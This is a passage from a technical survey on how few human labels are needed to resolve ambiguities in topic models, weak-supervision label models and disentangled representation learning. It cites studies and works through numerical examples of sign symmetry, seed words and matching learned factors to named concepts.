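With three topics, the condition can be pictured as a triangle with one topic at each corner, where each word's position shows how its probability divides among the topics. Anchor words sit on the corners. The weaker condition requires roughly that the words surround the circle inscribed in the triangle. Six words can do this even if none is an anchor. Two of them belong mainly to each topic, and each of those two has the rest of its probability in a different one of the other topics. It follows from the geometry that six such words are enough if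 each has more than two thirds of its probability in its main topic. "Refund", with 60 per cent in complaints and 20 in questions, could be one of the six.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with four anchor-word algorithms on two news collections, measuring how well each method's groupings matched the articles' known categories. On the first collection, their method was 98 per cent accurate with three topics, against 71 to 75 per cent for the others, and 74 per cent accurate with 25 topics, against 37 to 47 per cent. On the second, it was 79 per cent accurate with three topics, against 66 to 69 per cent, and 47 per cent accurate with 25, against 26 to 37 per cent. The anchor-word assumption was evidently a poor one for these collections, although their method, which relies on a weaker condition, also made many errors on the second.

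Chen and colleagues apply the same condition to documents instead of words. They prove that if the documents' topic weights are sufficiently scattered and the topics are linearly independent, the corners of the smallest K-cornered shape that encloses the documents are the true topics. The condition is easiest to meet when some documents are devoted to a single topic, but a collection without such documents can also meet it.

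In the example with only "refund" and "price", the true refund shares of the two topics were 60 and 20 per cent. The rule of Huang and colleagues puts the topics too far apart, at 100 and 0, while the rule of Chen and colleagues puts them too close together, at 50 and 30. These errors don't contradict either theorem, because with only two topics the first requires an anchor word for each topic and the second requires a pure document for each, and the example has neither. Someone has to judge which assumption suits the collection.

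The weaker condition also requires more data. Chen and colleagues note that, under separability, the error can shrink as 1/√(nd), where d is the number of documents and n the number of words in each. Their own bound, under the weaker condition, shrinks only as √(log(max(n, d))/n). A hundred times as many documents would cut the first by a factor of ten, but would not reduce the second unless the documents were also longer. Checking the weaker condition exactly is also computationally hard, so they propose testing it at random points and accepting a small chance of a wrong answer.

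### Words chosen by people

People can also steer a topic model by supplying words for the topics they want. Several papers call these words anchors, but "seed words" is clearer because they need not be unique to one topic. A person choosing a seed word judges a word instead of a document. The seed word can name a topic before the model finds it and change which topics the model finds.

A word that seems obvious can be a poor anchor. In *Tandem Anchoring*, Lund, Cook and colleagues (2017) tried to get a camera-bag topic from Amazon reviews with one word. "Camera" gave a general camera topic, and "bag" brought in bags for nappy bins. "Backpack" worked, but only because the collection contained no reviews of ordinary backpacks, so a user would have to know the collection well to think of it.

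The solution is to combine several words into one artificial anchor. The best of four methods was to take the harmonic mean of the words' co-occurrence rows, column by column. The harmonic mean stays close to the smallest value. If "diaper" has a probability of 5 per cent in the row for "bag" and 0.1 per cent in the row for "camera", the ordinary average is 2.55 per cent, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2 per cent. Only words that often appear with both "camera" and "bag" keep a high value.

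Lund and colleagues first tested the idea on 18,846 posts from 20 online newsgroups, using the words in each newsgroup's title as seeds. One title supplied "computer", "operating", "system", "microsoft", "windows" and "miscellaneous". Topics from the title words predicted a post's newsgroup better than topics from automatically chosen single anchors, even though a word like "miscellaneous" is barely related to the subject, because the harmonic mean limits the harm such words do.

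Twenty students then spent 20 to 30 minutes improving a set of topics, once with single words and once with combinations of words (two to four in the published examples). The combinations gave better predictions, and participants needed about nine fewer topics on average. With single words, they had often added a separate topic for each ambiguous word. Three quarters found individual changes easier to make with combinations, but only 55 per cent preferred the final topics that combinations produced.

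After finding the topics, Lund and colleagues trained a classifier on posts with known newsgroups. These accuracy figures therefore measure how much useful information the topics contained, not whether the seeds alone put posts in the right newsgroup. They do not show that a few words can replace labelled documents.

Counting seed words can miss even more labelling when the seeds are chosen using labelled documents. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (Gallagher, Reing and colleagues, 2016) used five seed words per category, but a program picked them by measuring which words best predicted existing document labels. The model finds topics that explain why certain words occur together, and seeding a word gives it extra weight in a chosen topic. For 1,237 hospital discharge summaries, which clinical experts had labelled for 15 conditions, seeding one topic at a time raised the F1 score by about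 0.1 on average and by up to 0.3. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1.) For 18,943 articles about disasters, seeding consistently improved classification for some disaster types and consistently worsened it for others. Gallagher and colleagues therefore advise checking the effect on each category separately.

Researchers chose words by hand to explore 869,091 tweets about the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri. They attached "riot" and "riots" to five topics at once. One topic was about looting and burning shops, while another was about tear gas, rubber bullets and police riot gear. Someone who used "riot" as the only anchor word for a topic about violent protesters could have ended up with a topic about the police instead.

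*Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (Eshima, Imai and Sasaki, 2020) treats the seeds only as suggestions. Each topic with keywords has two word lists, one containing only those keywords and one containing the whole vocabulary, and the model learns from the documents how often to draw from each. People name these topics when they choose the keywords, so their order is fixed. The model can also include topics without keywords, for subjects nobody thought of.

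Eshima and colleagues applied the model to 4,421 bills from the United States Congress. They used 21 topics with an average of 20 keywords each, or about 420 judgements about words, and took the keywords from the descriptions that human coders had used to classify the bills. Without keywords, the same model failed to find topics for labour and foreign trade, and mixed immigration with crime. With keywords, it separated all four. Only 52 bills were mainly about immigration, so someone labelling bills at random would need about 250 labels for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Keywords avoid that search, and they also made most results less dependent on the random starting point.

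The exception was "government operations", the largest topic, with almost a fifth of the bills. Its keywords, which included "administrative", "capital" and "collection", rarely occurred in those bills. The leading words of the resulting topic, such as "expense" and "appropriation", were a poor guide to its subject. Although the topic had its correct name from the start, the classification was no better than without keywords.

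Fewer keywords can be enough to make results more stable. For 7,497 Japanese election manifestos, Eshima and colleagues used one to four keywords for each of 16 topics, drawn from a survey of candidates. They estimated how much space ruling-party candidates gave to national policy before and after an electoral reform. The estimates changed little whether the model had 5, 10 or 15 extra topics without keywords, while a standard model's estimates varied widely. With no extra topics, the keyword model was also unreliable, because its 16 topics did not cover everything in the manifestos. The manifestos had no human topic labels, so the comparison could not test accuracy.

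Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, use anchor words to keep the meaning of topics constant across repeated analyses. They measure uncertainty by resampling the documents many times. If each sample had its own anchors, topic 7 might be about coffee flavours in one sample and citrus in the next, so they choose the anchors once and keep them fixed. People then need to interpret the topics only once. They prefer to let an algorithm choose the anchors, which in their experience works better than choosing by hand. Their method assigns no topic to a document without any anchor words, which could be a serious problem for short customer messages. In a study of Canadian beer reviews, they examined 50 topics by hand to find the ones that measured particular flavours, and found that some flavours were spread over several topics.

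## Data programming: deciding which way combined noisy votes point

Keyword rules can also vote on individual messages, for example by marking every message containing "refund" as a complaint. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to combine the votes of such rules, called labelling functions, which can also be database lookups, trained models or one crowd worker's answers. The paper's example task is finding sentences that describe a gene as the cause of a disease. One function looks up the gene and disease in a database and is usually right but rarely votes, while another matches a phrase and votes often but makes more mistakes.

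Unlike the topics in a topic model, these votes already name a category. But a rule can be wrong more often than right, in which case most of the messages it marks "complaint" are not complaints. Interpreting the votes therefore still requires knowing whether they point toward or away from the category they name.

Without any correct labels, a label model estimates how often each function is right and combines the votes into a probable class for each item. A classifier trained on these classes can classify items on which no function votes. In the simplest version, function i votes with probability βᵢ, its vote is right with probability αᵢ, and the functions err independently given the true class. The label model estimates α and β by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable.

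Dawid and Skene published a precursor of this method in 1979 to estimate the error rates of observers. *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes their method as giving each source a confusion matrix, which lists how often the source gives each answer for each true class, such as "order" when the truth is "complaint". An algorithm estimates the probable class of each item from the current matrices, re-estimates the matrices from those classes, and repeats until the estimates converge. Ratner and colleagues applied the idea to a small number of functions that each vote on much of the data, and let users declare that two functions are near copies or that one corrects the other.

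With the same rules, the label model scored on average 2.34 F1 points higher than scripts that took the vote of the first rule to fire, across tasks in news, genomics and pharmacogenomics. In a separate trial, a handful of bioinformatics researchers wrote functions to find mentions of diseases, without a labelled training set. In under eight hours, their results came within 10 F1 points of a model trained on hand-labelled data.

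Ratner and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed number of functions, the error falls with the number of unlabelled items at the same rate as it would with labelled ones. The proof for independent functions assumes that each one is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time when it votes, which also settles which way the votes point. The researchers call the range arbitrary, though it roughly matches their experience.

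### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three rules each vote "complaint" or "not a complaint" on every customer message. Rule A is right 80 per cent of the time, rule B 70 per cent and rule C 75 per cent. A rule's signed accuracy is the share of its votes that are right minus the share that are wrong, so it is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. Guessing at random gives a signed accuracy of 0, and always being wrong gives −1.

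The program doesn't know these figures, but it can count how often two rules agree. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, that happens on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of messages. Agreement minus disagreement is then 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, which is exactly the product of the two signed accuracies, 0.6 × 0.4. In the same way, A and C give 0.30, and B and C give 0.20. Three products are enough to work out three accuracies:

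- A: √(0.24 × 0.30 / 0.20) = 0.6
- B: √(0.24 × 0.20 / 0.30) = 0.4
- C: √(0.30 × 0.20 / 0.24) = 0.5

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use this triplet method and note that it gives each accuracy only "up to sign". Reversing all three signs leaves every product the same. Reversing only A's sign would change two of the products, so the data rule that out. Of the eight possible combinations of signs, two fit the data: either all three rules are right more often than wrong, or all three are wrong more often than right. With the second combination, the program would file most complaints as "not a complaint", and more messages would not reveal the mistake.

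### Assuming that most rules beat chance

*Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the label model as "not identifiable due to the symmetry" and resolves this by assuming that every function is right more than half the time. Chen and colleagues similarly assume that no source disagrees with the truth on average.

A single accuracy figure for each function can hide how often its positive votes are wrong. Xu and colleagues used four functions that each ranked about 500 passages for every insurance question, then voted for the top passage and against the bottom half. Fewer than 4 per cent of one function's votes for a passage were right. Its overall accuracy was still well above chance, because very few passages answer any given question and nearly all its votes against passages were right.

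Wu and colleagues assume only that, for each class, most functions beat chance. They generated random tables of votes with random true classes, discarded the roughly 80 per cent that broke this assumption, and trained a neural network to predict the classes from the votes. Its score averaged 69.0 over 14 real data sets. When they required every function to beat chance on every class, the average fell to 67.6, because the functions in the real data sets didn't meet that condition.

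Knowing each class's share of the collection can replace the assumption. If complaints make up 10 per cent of messages, a rule that is right 80 per cent of the time on both classes votes "complaint" on 26 per cent of messages, while a rule that is wrong 80 per cent of the time on both votes "complaint" on 74 per cent. The symmetry is therefore exact only if the classes are equally common or their shares are unknown.

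### What one correct label can settle

Suppose now that the classes are equally common and we don't assume that the rules beat chance. All three rules are right on 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 42 per cent of messages and wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.5 per cent. So when all three agree, they are right with probability 0.42/0.435, or about 0.97.

One correct label from a clerk on one of these messages therefore nearly settles the sign. If both combinations of signs seemed equally plausible beforehand and the label matches the votes, the odds become 28 to 1 that the rules beat chance. A second matching label raises the odds to 784 to 1. With three labels on such messages, the majority gives the wrong sign about 0.35 per cent of the time.

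A label is much weaker evidence where the rules conflict. When B and C outvote A, they are right only 64 per cent of the time, so a label that matches them gives odds of 7 to 4 that the sign is right. Across all messages, the majority of the three rules is right 84.5 per cent of the time. Simply counting how many labels on random messages match the majority takes nine labels to bring the risk of a wrong sign below 1 per cent.

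One label can settle the sign for all the rules because their agreement on shared items shows how their signs are related. If some rules voted only on English messages and the others only on French ones, each set would need its own label. Overlap can be small in practice. In the pharmacogenomics task of Ratner and colleagues, seven rules voted on about 129,000 of roughly 1.7 million items, but only about 6,000 received more than one vote.

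### Several classes

With several classes, the program can swap class names in every rule's confusion matrix without changing the probability of the votes. If the matrices are otherwise determined, K−1 labels are enough for K classes, as they were for K groups, provided that each label is for a different class and on a message where the rules agree.

Some classes can't be told apart no matter how many messages the rules vote on. *Creating Training Sets via Weak Indirect Supervision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies sources that vote on related classes instead of the ones people want. Suppose a company wants to separate complaints about late deliveries from complaints about wrong bills, but its rules vote only "complaint" or "not a complaint". Both classes are kinds of complaint, so the votes can't separate them.

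The paper proves a general version of this for its own label model. The model allows four relations between two classes: one contains the other, is contained in it, overlaps with it or excludes it. If the stated relations are consistent and no source always favours the same wanted class, two wanted classes are indistinguishable exactly when each has the same relation to every class the sources can vote for. In preliminary experiments, violating the condition for distinguishability lowered performance by about 10 points.

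The remedy is to add one more class and functions that vote for it. A rule that votes "billing problem" would be enough here, because that class includes wrong bills and excludes late deliveries. Stating those two relations also establishes which class is which, so the program needs no naming label. Without such a rule, a clerk could still label individual messages, but would have to use them to train a new classifier, because the existing votes don't distinguish wrong bills from late deliveries.

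*Integrated Weak Learning* (Hayes, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which trains the label model and the final classifier together, describes another ambiguity besides swapped category names. Suppose a rule votes "complaint" on 40 per cent of messages with a certain wording. If the rule is right 80 per cent of the time, a third of those messages are complaints. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, 37.5 per cent are. Both possibilities fit the votes, and a human label that only identifies which category is "complaint" can't show which is correct, because the word means the same in both.

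The triplet method avoids this ambiguity by using the agreement between rules. Hayes and colleagues' formula scores each rule's votes separately, so adding rules does not remove the ambiguity. They find that a "relatively small number" of correct labels helps, but do not establish how many are necessary. When they have no correct labels, they start training from a majority vote, which again assumes that most rules are right.

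### Rules that share mistakes

The triplet method depends on independent errors. Suppose rules B and C look for some of the same words, so that they agree on 80 per cent of messages instead of 60. Each is right as often as before, but agreement minus disagreement for the pair is now 0.60 instead of 0.20. The formula then gives these results:

| Rule | Actually right | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 67% |
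| B | 70% | 85% |
| C | 75% | 93% |

The best rule now looks like the worst, and more unlabelled messages would only make the wrong estimates more precise. The model would also be too confident when all three rules agree, putting the chance that they are right at 99.4 per cent when it is actually 93 per cent. One label on such a message would still be good evidence about the sign, but would do little to correct the accuracy estimates.

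Three copies of one rule always agree, so the formula rates each of them as perfect. Several prompts to the same language model could come close to this. If each pair of three prompts agrees on 96 per cent of messages, the triplet method estimates that each prompt is right 98 per cent of the time, even if all three repeat the model's misunderstanding of the category. Zhang and colleagues, in *Stronger Than You Think*, cite several proposals for language models to write the labelling functions. Functions written by one model could also share mistakes, so a few human labels should go to messages on which they all agree.

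Chen and colleagues suggest a partial correction. For each rule, the program estimates its accuracy from every pair of other rules and takes the median. With ten rules, that gives 36 estimates for each. If every rule shares mistakes with exactly one other, 12 of the 36 are unreliable, but with enough data the median can still be accurate. If most rules share mistakes, the median will be wrong.

They tested this on film reviews, using rules that voted according to positive and negative words. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the label model's F1 score was 64.8 without the correction and 68.1 with it. When they instead estimated the rules' accuracies from labelled reviews, the score was 64.7 with 40 labels, 68.9 with 120, 70.8 with 400 and 71.8 with all 40,000. So 40 labels were about as useful as 40,000 unlabelled reviews without the correction, and 120 were slightly more useful than 40,000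 unlabelled reviews with it. In simulations where the rules erred independently, one labelled example was worth fewer than five unlabelled ones.

Combining the two kinds of data was usually best. With 120 labels, the combined estimate scored 69.6, better than the estimate from either kind alone, but with only 40 it scored 67.1, worse than the corrected unlabelled estimate alone.

The method can also fail if the rules are independent but most of them are wrong more often than right. Suppose A is right only 20 per cent of the time and B only 30 per cent, while C is still right 75 per cent. A and B agree more often than not, and both tend to disagree with C. Anyone who assumes that most rules beat chance will trust A and B and reverse C's votes. The combined result will be wrong on 84.5 per cent of messages. One correct label on a message where A and B agree and C disagrees would expose the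 error with probability 0.97.

### Are clean labels better used for training?

If people have to supply some correct labels anyway, they could train a classifier on them directly and skip the rules. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight English text data sets with five methods for training on weak labels. Most weak labels in these data sets came from simple rules, not language models.

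The methods relied on clean labels more than they seemed to. All of them did better than the weak labels when researchers used clean labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. But when researchers made those choices using weak labels, the methods barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

Zhu and colleagues then trained classifiers on the clean labels alone. With fewer than five clean examples per class, this did worse than COSINE, one of the best methods for weak labels. With 10 per class, it did better than COSINE on three of four text classification tasks. To do better on classifying relations between words, it needed 10 to 20 per class, and on finding names in text, it needed as few as 50 labelled sentences for one data set and 400 for another. Training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones also helped, but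 with 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences for finding names), the weak labels added less than 1 per cent on six of the eight data sets.

Zhang and colleagues replied in 2025 that the data sets were too easy. They confirmed that direct training needed fewer than 200 clean labels to match weak supervision on four of six older data sets. It needed more than 1,000 on two harder sets, one of banking queries with 77 possible intents and the other of Amazon reviews in 31 categories.

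The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels for 77 intents is 13 per class, close to the 10 that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on easier tasks. For the 31 Amazon categories, the same thousand labels is 32 per class, a clearer advantage for the rules. Much of the difference in the total therefore comes from the number of classes. Rules also help more when some classes are rare, for a similar reason. In a set of contract terms where one class makes up over 90 per cent of the data, training on 200 clean labels alone gave an F1 score of 0.35, while training on weak labels and then the same 200 gave 0.58.

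Better rules also raise the number of clean labels needed to match them. For a task about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience, changed some keywords and revised seven rules to include the distance between the two names in the text. The precision of the combined votes rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and direct training needed about 1,600 clean labels to catch up, instead of about 800. Rules are also easier to reuse than labels. After machine translation, rules written for English voice-assistant commands were as useful as more than 1,000 clean labels in both Chinese and Japanese.

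Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the share of training examples with correct labels. On a data set of questions in six classes, training on about 50 correct labels gave an F1 score of 52, training on the weak labels gave 65, and training on both gave 67. Once a tenth of the examples had correct labels, training on those examples alone was competitive on most data sets.

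Although labelling unanimous messages is better for finding out which way the votes point, clean labels on disputed messages are more useful for teaching a classifier where the votes go wrong. In the example with three independent rules, a correct label contradicts the majority on 36 per cent of the messages where B and C outvote A, but on only 3 per cent of those where all the rules agree. Zhu and colleagues found that performance was best when around 50 per cent of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and dropped substantially when more than 70 per cent did.

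### Majority votes and uncounted labels

More elaborate label models don't always beat a simple majority vote. Across Wu and colleagues' 14 data sets, majority vote averaged 65.0, compared with 60.6 for Ratner and colleagues' model, 59.6 for a triplet method and 44.5 for Dawid and Skene's method. Zhang and colleagues also found majority vote among the best, though on their data sets Dawid and Skene's method did about as well.

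In the example with three rules, rule A would have to be right more than 87.5 per cent of the time to outweigh B and C together. At 80 per cent, the ideal weighting makes the same decisions as a majority vote, so estimating the weights can only add errors. But a majority vote still makes the same assumption about the sign, because it counts every vote as cast.

Published counts often leave out some of the labels behind these results. Zhang and colleagues' crossover points, for example, exclude the labelled examples they read while writing the rules. Hayes and colleagues report results with "0%" labelled data, but used between 500 and 12,000 labelled validation examples per data set to decide when to stop training. For the questions in six classes, they counted about 50 labels but not the 500 used for validation.

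## Disentangled representations: matching learned factors to named ones

Labelling functions vote on one category, but a picture can vary in several ways at once. Suppose a program is given a million pictures, each showing one object that can range in shape from square to round, in size from small to large and in colour from red to blue. The program compresses each picture into three numbers, from which it can redraw the picture. If the first number changes only with size, the second only with colour and the third only with shape, the numbers form a disentangled representation. If enlarging the object changes all three numbers, the representation is entangled, though the program may redraw the pictures just as well.

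Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that researchers share this intuition but have not agreed on a formal definition. Most methods use a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network encodes each picture as a short list of numbers (ten in the paper's experiments) and a second network redraws the picture from them. Extra penalties during training push the numbers to be statistically independent, in the hope that independent numbers will correspond to the factors people have in mind.

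### Why independence is not enough

Independent Gaussian factors have the rotation symmetry described earlier for anger and urgency. If size and colour have independent standard normal scores z₁ and z₂, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new scores that fit equally well:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Enlarging the object changes both u and v, but a decoder can convert them back into size and colour and draw the same pictures with the same probabilities.

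When factors fill a square, their axes can be identified only if the mixing is linear, and neural networks can also mix factors nonlinearly. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, infinitely many completely entangled codes fit the data equally well. In their proof, they convert each factor to its percentile and then to a normal score, rotate the scores, and reverse the two conversions.

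For example, suppose sizes and colours are spread evenly. An object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for colour has normal scores of 1 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −0.71, which are the 76th and 24th percentiles. If the object shrinks to the median size and keeps its colour, both new coordinates move to the 50th percentile. Yet over the whole collection the new coordinates are independent and evenly spread, like size and colour.

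The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because a network's design may happen to favour the right code. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how often it does, using six methods, seven data sets and 50 random starting points. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. A model with poor settings and a lucky starting point could easily score higher than one with the best settings and an unlucky starting point. Settings that had worked on another data set beat a random choice only 59.3 per cent of the time, and the researchers found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision.

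### Information that rules out rotations

Extra information about how the pictures arose can replace some of that supervision. Suppose the program receives a second batch of pictures in which sizes vary only half as much. Size and colour are still uncorrelated in this batch, but u and v have a correlation of 0.6. The program can then rule out the rotated axes if it also receives the batch number of each picture. The batch number is an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside the data that doesn't give the value of any factor.

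Nonlinear mixing requires more batches. In *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026) prove that r + 2 batches determine r factors up to their order, scale and starting point, provided that the batches differ enough and in the way the model assumes. They tested this on simulated physical systems. They used four batches for a damped spring with two factors, stiffness and damping. The learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true factors on three batches centred on chosen values, and 0.71 on the base batch.

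In simulated magnets, the single factor was how strongly the atoms' spins line up. One anchor label, a reference value at one temperature, was enough to put the learned coordinate on roughly the right scale. Fixing both an unknown scale and an unknown starting point would ordinarily take two reference values.

Time and interventions help in a similar way. If only the object's size changes between two frames of a video, one coordinate changes in a disentangled code, while both change in a rotated one. Fokkema and colleagues say such methods usually recover the factors up to a permutation and a separate transformation of each factor. That transformation may be a rescaling or a nonlinear function, and some methods recover only blocks of coordinates.

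A record of interventions can even supply the names. If the record shows that someone changed the size at frame 40, the coordinate that moved at frame 40 must be size. CITRIS-VAE, one of the methods Fokkema and colleagues tested, trains on such a record and outputs its factors in the correct order, so they had to shuffle the output to create a matching problem.

### Two uses for a hundred labelled pictures

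Without this kind of information, a few labels can still separate good codes from bad ones. Locatello and colleagues tested this in their few-label study, which trained over 52,000 models on four data sets and appeared at a conference in 2020. They had either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples, with four kinds of label:

- exact labels, which gave the true value of every factor
- coarse labels, which sorted each factor into at most five values
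- noisy labels, each with a 10 per cent chance of being random
- partial labels, which covered only two randomly chosen factors per picture

The first way to use the labels was to choose the best of the models trained without them. For each method, the researchers trained 36 models, using six settings with six random starts for each. They scored each model on the labelled pictures, for example with the mutual information gap. For a given factor, this is the information carried by the most informative coordinate minus that carried by the next best, divided by the total information in the factor. If one coordinate carries 80 per cent of the information about size and the next best carries 10 per cent, the gap is 0.7. If the top two carry equal amounts, it is zero.

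The score does not depend on the order of the coordinates, so here the labels mainly help distinguish good codes from entangled ones. The same labels also name the coordinates, because calculating the score shows which one carries the most information about size. Choosing one model out of 36 takes only about 5.2 bits of information (log₂ 36), which may help explain why selecting models with 1,000 examples worked little better than with 100.

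The second way was to use the labels in training, by adding a term that penalises differences between the first coordinate and the first factor, the second coordinate and the second factor, and so on. Each coordinate's name is therefore fixed before training starts. Of every 100 labelled examples, 90 were used for this term and 10 for selecting a model.

With 100 exactly labelled examples, training with labels did better than selection alone in 70.5 per cent of trials, each using a randomly chosen data set and measure of disentanglement. The figure was 64.8 per cent with coarse labels, 67.5 per cent with noisy ones and only 50.0 per cent with partial ones. With 1,000 partially labelled examples, it was 62.6 per cent. Models trained on the labelled pictures alone did worse than those that also used unlabelled pictures.

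These percentages depend on how the researchers selected the competing models. One of their three selection scores was unreliable with 100 examples because it requires training a classifier for every factor. Training with 100 exactly labelled examples beat models selected by the mutual information gap in 54 to 65 per cent of trials, depending on the method. When the labels were partial, training beat selection in 34 to 48 per cent of trials, so selection was the better use of those labels.

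Training also relied on the order of the values, for example that size 3 lies between sizes 2 and 4. When the researchers shuffled the order, models trained with 100 examples beat those selected by the mutual information gap in only 31 to 40 per cent of trials. This kind of training may therefore work poorly for factors with no natural order, such as the type of car.

### Counting the annotations

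The cost of these labels depends on how many factors each picture has. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) lists six factors for Shapes3D, a set of pictures of one object in a room: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and rotation. The number of annotations for each data set is:

| Data set | Factors | 100 examples, all factors | 100 examples, two factors each | 1,000 examples, all factors |
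|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 3 | 300 | 200 | 3,000 |
| SmallNORB | 4 or 5 | 400 or 500 | 200 | 4,000 or 5,000 |
| dSprites | 5 | 500 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 600 | 200 | 6,000 |

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) gives five factors for SmallNORB, a set of images of toys, while *DAVA* (2023) lists four: object type, elevation, horizontal angle and lighting.

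Comparing exact and partial labels therefore also means comparing different amounts of work. On Shapes3D, partial labelling takes a third as many annotations as exact labelling and gives each factor about 33 labels on average. Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling more factors coarsely instead of fewer factors precisely.

Some studies that report using no labels have still relied on human judgement. Researchers often vary one coordinate at a time, look at how the redrawn picture changes, and keep the models whose coordinates seem to control one thing each. Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers should report this as supervision. For 36 models with ten coordinates each, someone would have to inspect 360 series of pictures, which is more than the 300 annotations for a hundred cars.

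*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) also warns that naming coordinates by eye is slow and can make results worse, particularly when a factor such as hair colour is spread over several coordinates. The paper instead uses labels to find the relevant coordinates automatically. One version trains a classifier to predict each factor and checks which coordinates the classifier relies on. Automatic mapping raised one model's scores on two tasks only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70 and from 0.67 to 0.71, so the main benefit was less human work.

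### Finding the right coordinate for each concept

Fokkema and colleagues study the matching step separately. They assume that an earlier method has recovered the factors, except for their order and a transformation of each one. They then learn an "alignment map" from the learned coordinates M₁, …, M_d to the human concepts C₁, …, C_d. The map consists of a permutation, which assigns a coordinate to each concept, and a function for each concept that converts the coordinate to the human scale. For example, the map might assign coordinate 2 to size and calculate the size in centimetres as 5 plus 3 times the coordinate's value.

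The first step is to predict each concept from all the coordinates at once, using the labelled examples. To allow for curves, the program can replace each coordinate with p features, such as the pieces of a flexible curve called a spline. It then fits a linear regression with a penalty known as the group lasso. For concept i, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/n)‖Cᵢ − Φβ‖² + λ√p (‖β¹‖ + … + ‖βᵈ‖).

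Here n is the number of labelled examples, Φ contains their features, and βʲ contains the p coefficients of coordinate j. The first part measures the prediction error. The second penalises each coordinate's coefficients as a group, which tends to set all the coefficients of an irrelevant coordinate to exactly zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second step is to match concepts to coordinates. Suppose the sizes of the fitted groups of coefficients are:

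| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shape | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The program finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total, because taking the largest entry in each row would assign coordinate 1 to both size and colour. Size takes coordinate 1, colour takes coordinate 2 and shape takes coordinate 3, for a total of 2.0. Swapping size and colour would lower the total to 1.3. As with matching categories to groups, the program can find the best matching without trying every permutation.

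### How many examples the theorem requires

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the matching is entirely correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated and

n ≥ 64c²σ² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the concept values, and c is a constant that increases with the correlation allowed between coordinates. E is the error allowed in the coefficients, and it must be less than half the size of the true coefficients to guarantee the right match. The number of factors d appears only inside a logarithm, much as it does in the count for fully annotated yes-or-no factors.

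Suppose each concept is a rescaled coordinate with a true coefficient of 1, the noise is 0.1, and no correlation exceeds 1/28. For a 95 per cent chance of matching every factor correctly, the formula requires about 2,500 examples for ten factors and about 3,500 for a hundred. Ten times as many factors need only 40 per cent more examples, but each example needs ten times as many annotations, so the total rises from 25,000 annotations to 350,000.

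The theorem requires every correlation between coordinates to be below 1/14, or about 0.07, even when each coordinate has only one feature. This limit applies to correlations in the labelled examples, where even independent factors are correlated by chance. With 20 random examples, a chance correlation is typically around 0.2, positive or negative. With ten independent factors, it takes about 1,150 random examples to have an even chance that all 45 pairwise correlations are below the limit. The theorem therefore rarely covers a small random sample, though someone could choose examples in which the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated.

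The method itself tolerates much more correlation. In simulations with up to a hundred factors, Fokkema and colleagues found few matching errors even when the correlation was quite high. But when two factors are perfectly correlated, as anger and urgency were, no number of labels is enough to distinguish them.

They also give a version for more general curves, based on kernels, which measure how similar two values of a coordinate are. For this version they prove only that the matching becomes correct as the number of examples grows without limit, so the theorem doesn't specify how many labels to collect.

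### Naming a factor and measuring it

The experiments needed far fewer examples than the theorem does. In one, ten hidden factors passed through a random neural network to produce 20 observed numbers. Two methods learned representations from the unlabelled observations and a record of actions that affected the factors. DMS-VAE, which assumes that each action affects few factors, separated them well, while iVAE separated them poorly. Fokkema and colleagues then applied the linear version of their matching method, with these average results over 50 runs:

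| Labelled examples | Matching error, DMS-VAE | R², DMS-VAE | Matching error, iVAE | R², iVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The matching error is the share of concepts assigned to the wrong coordinate. Random matching would give an average error of 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in a concept that the fitted function predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

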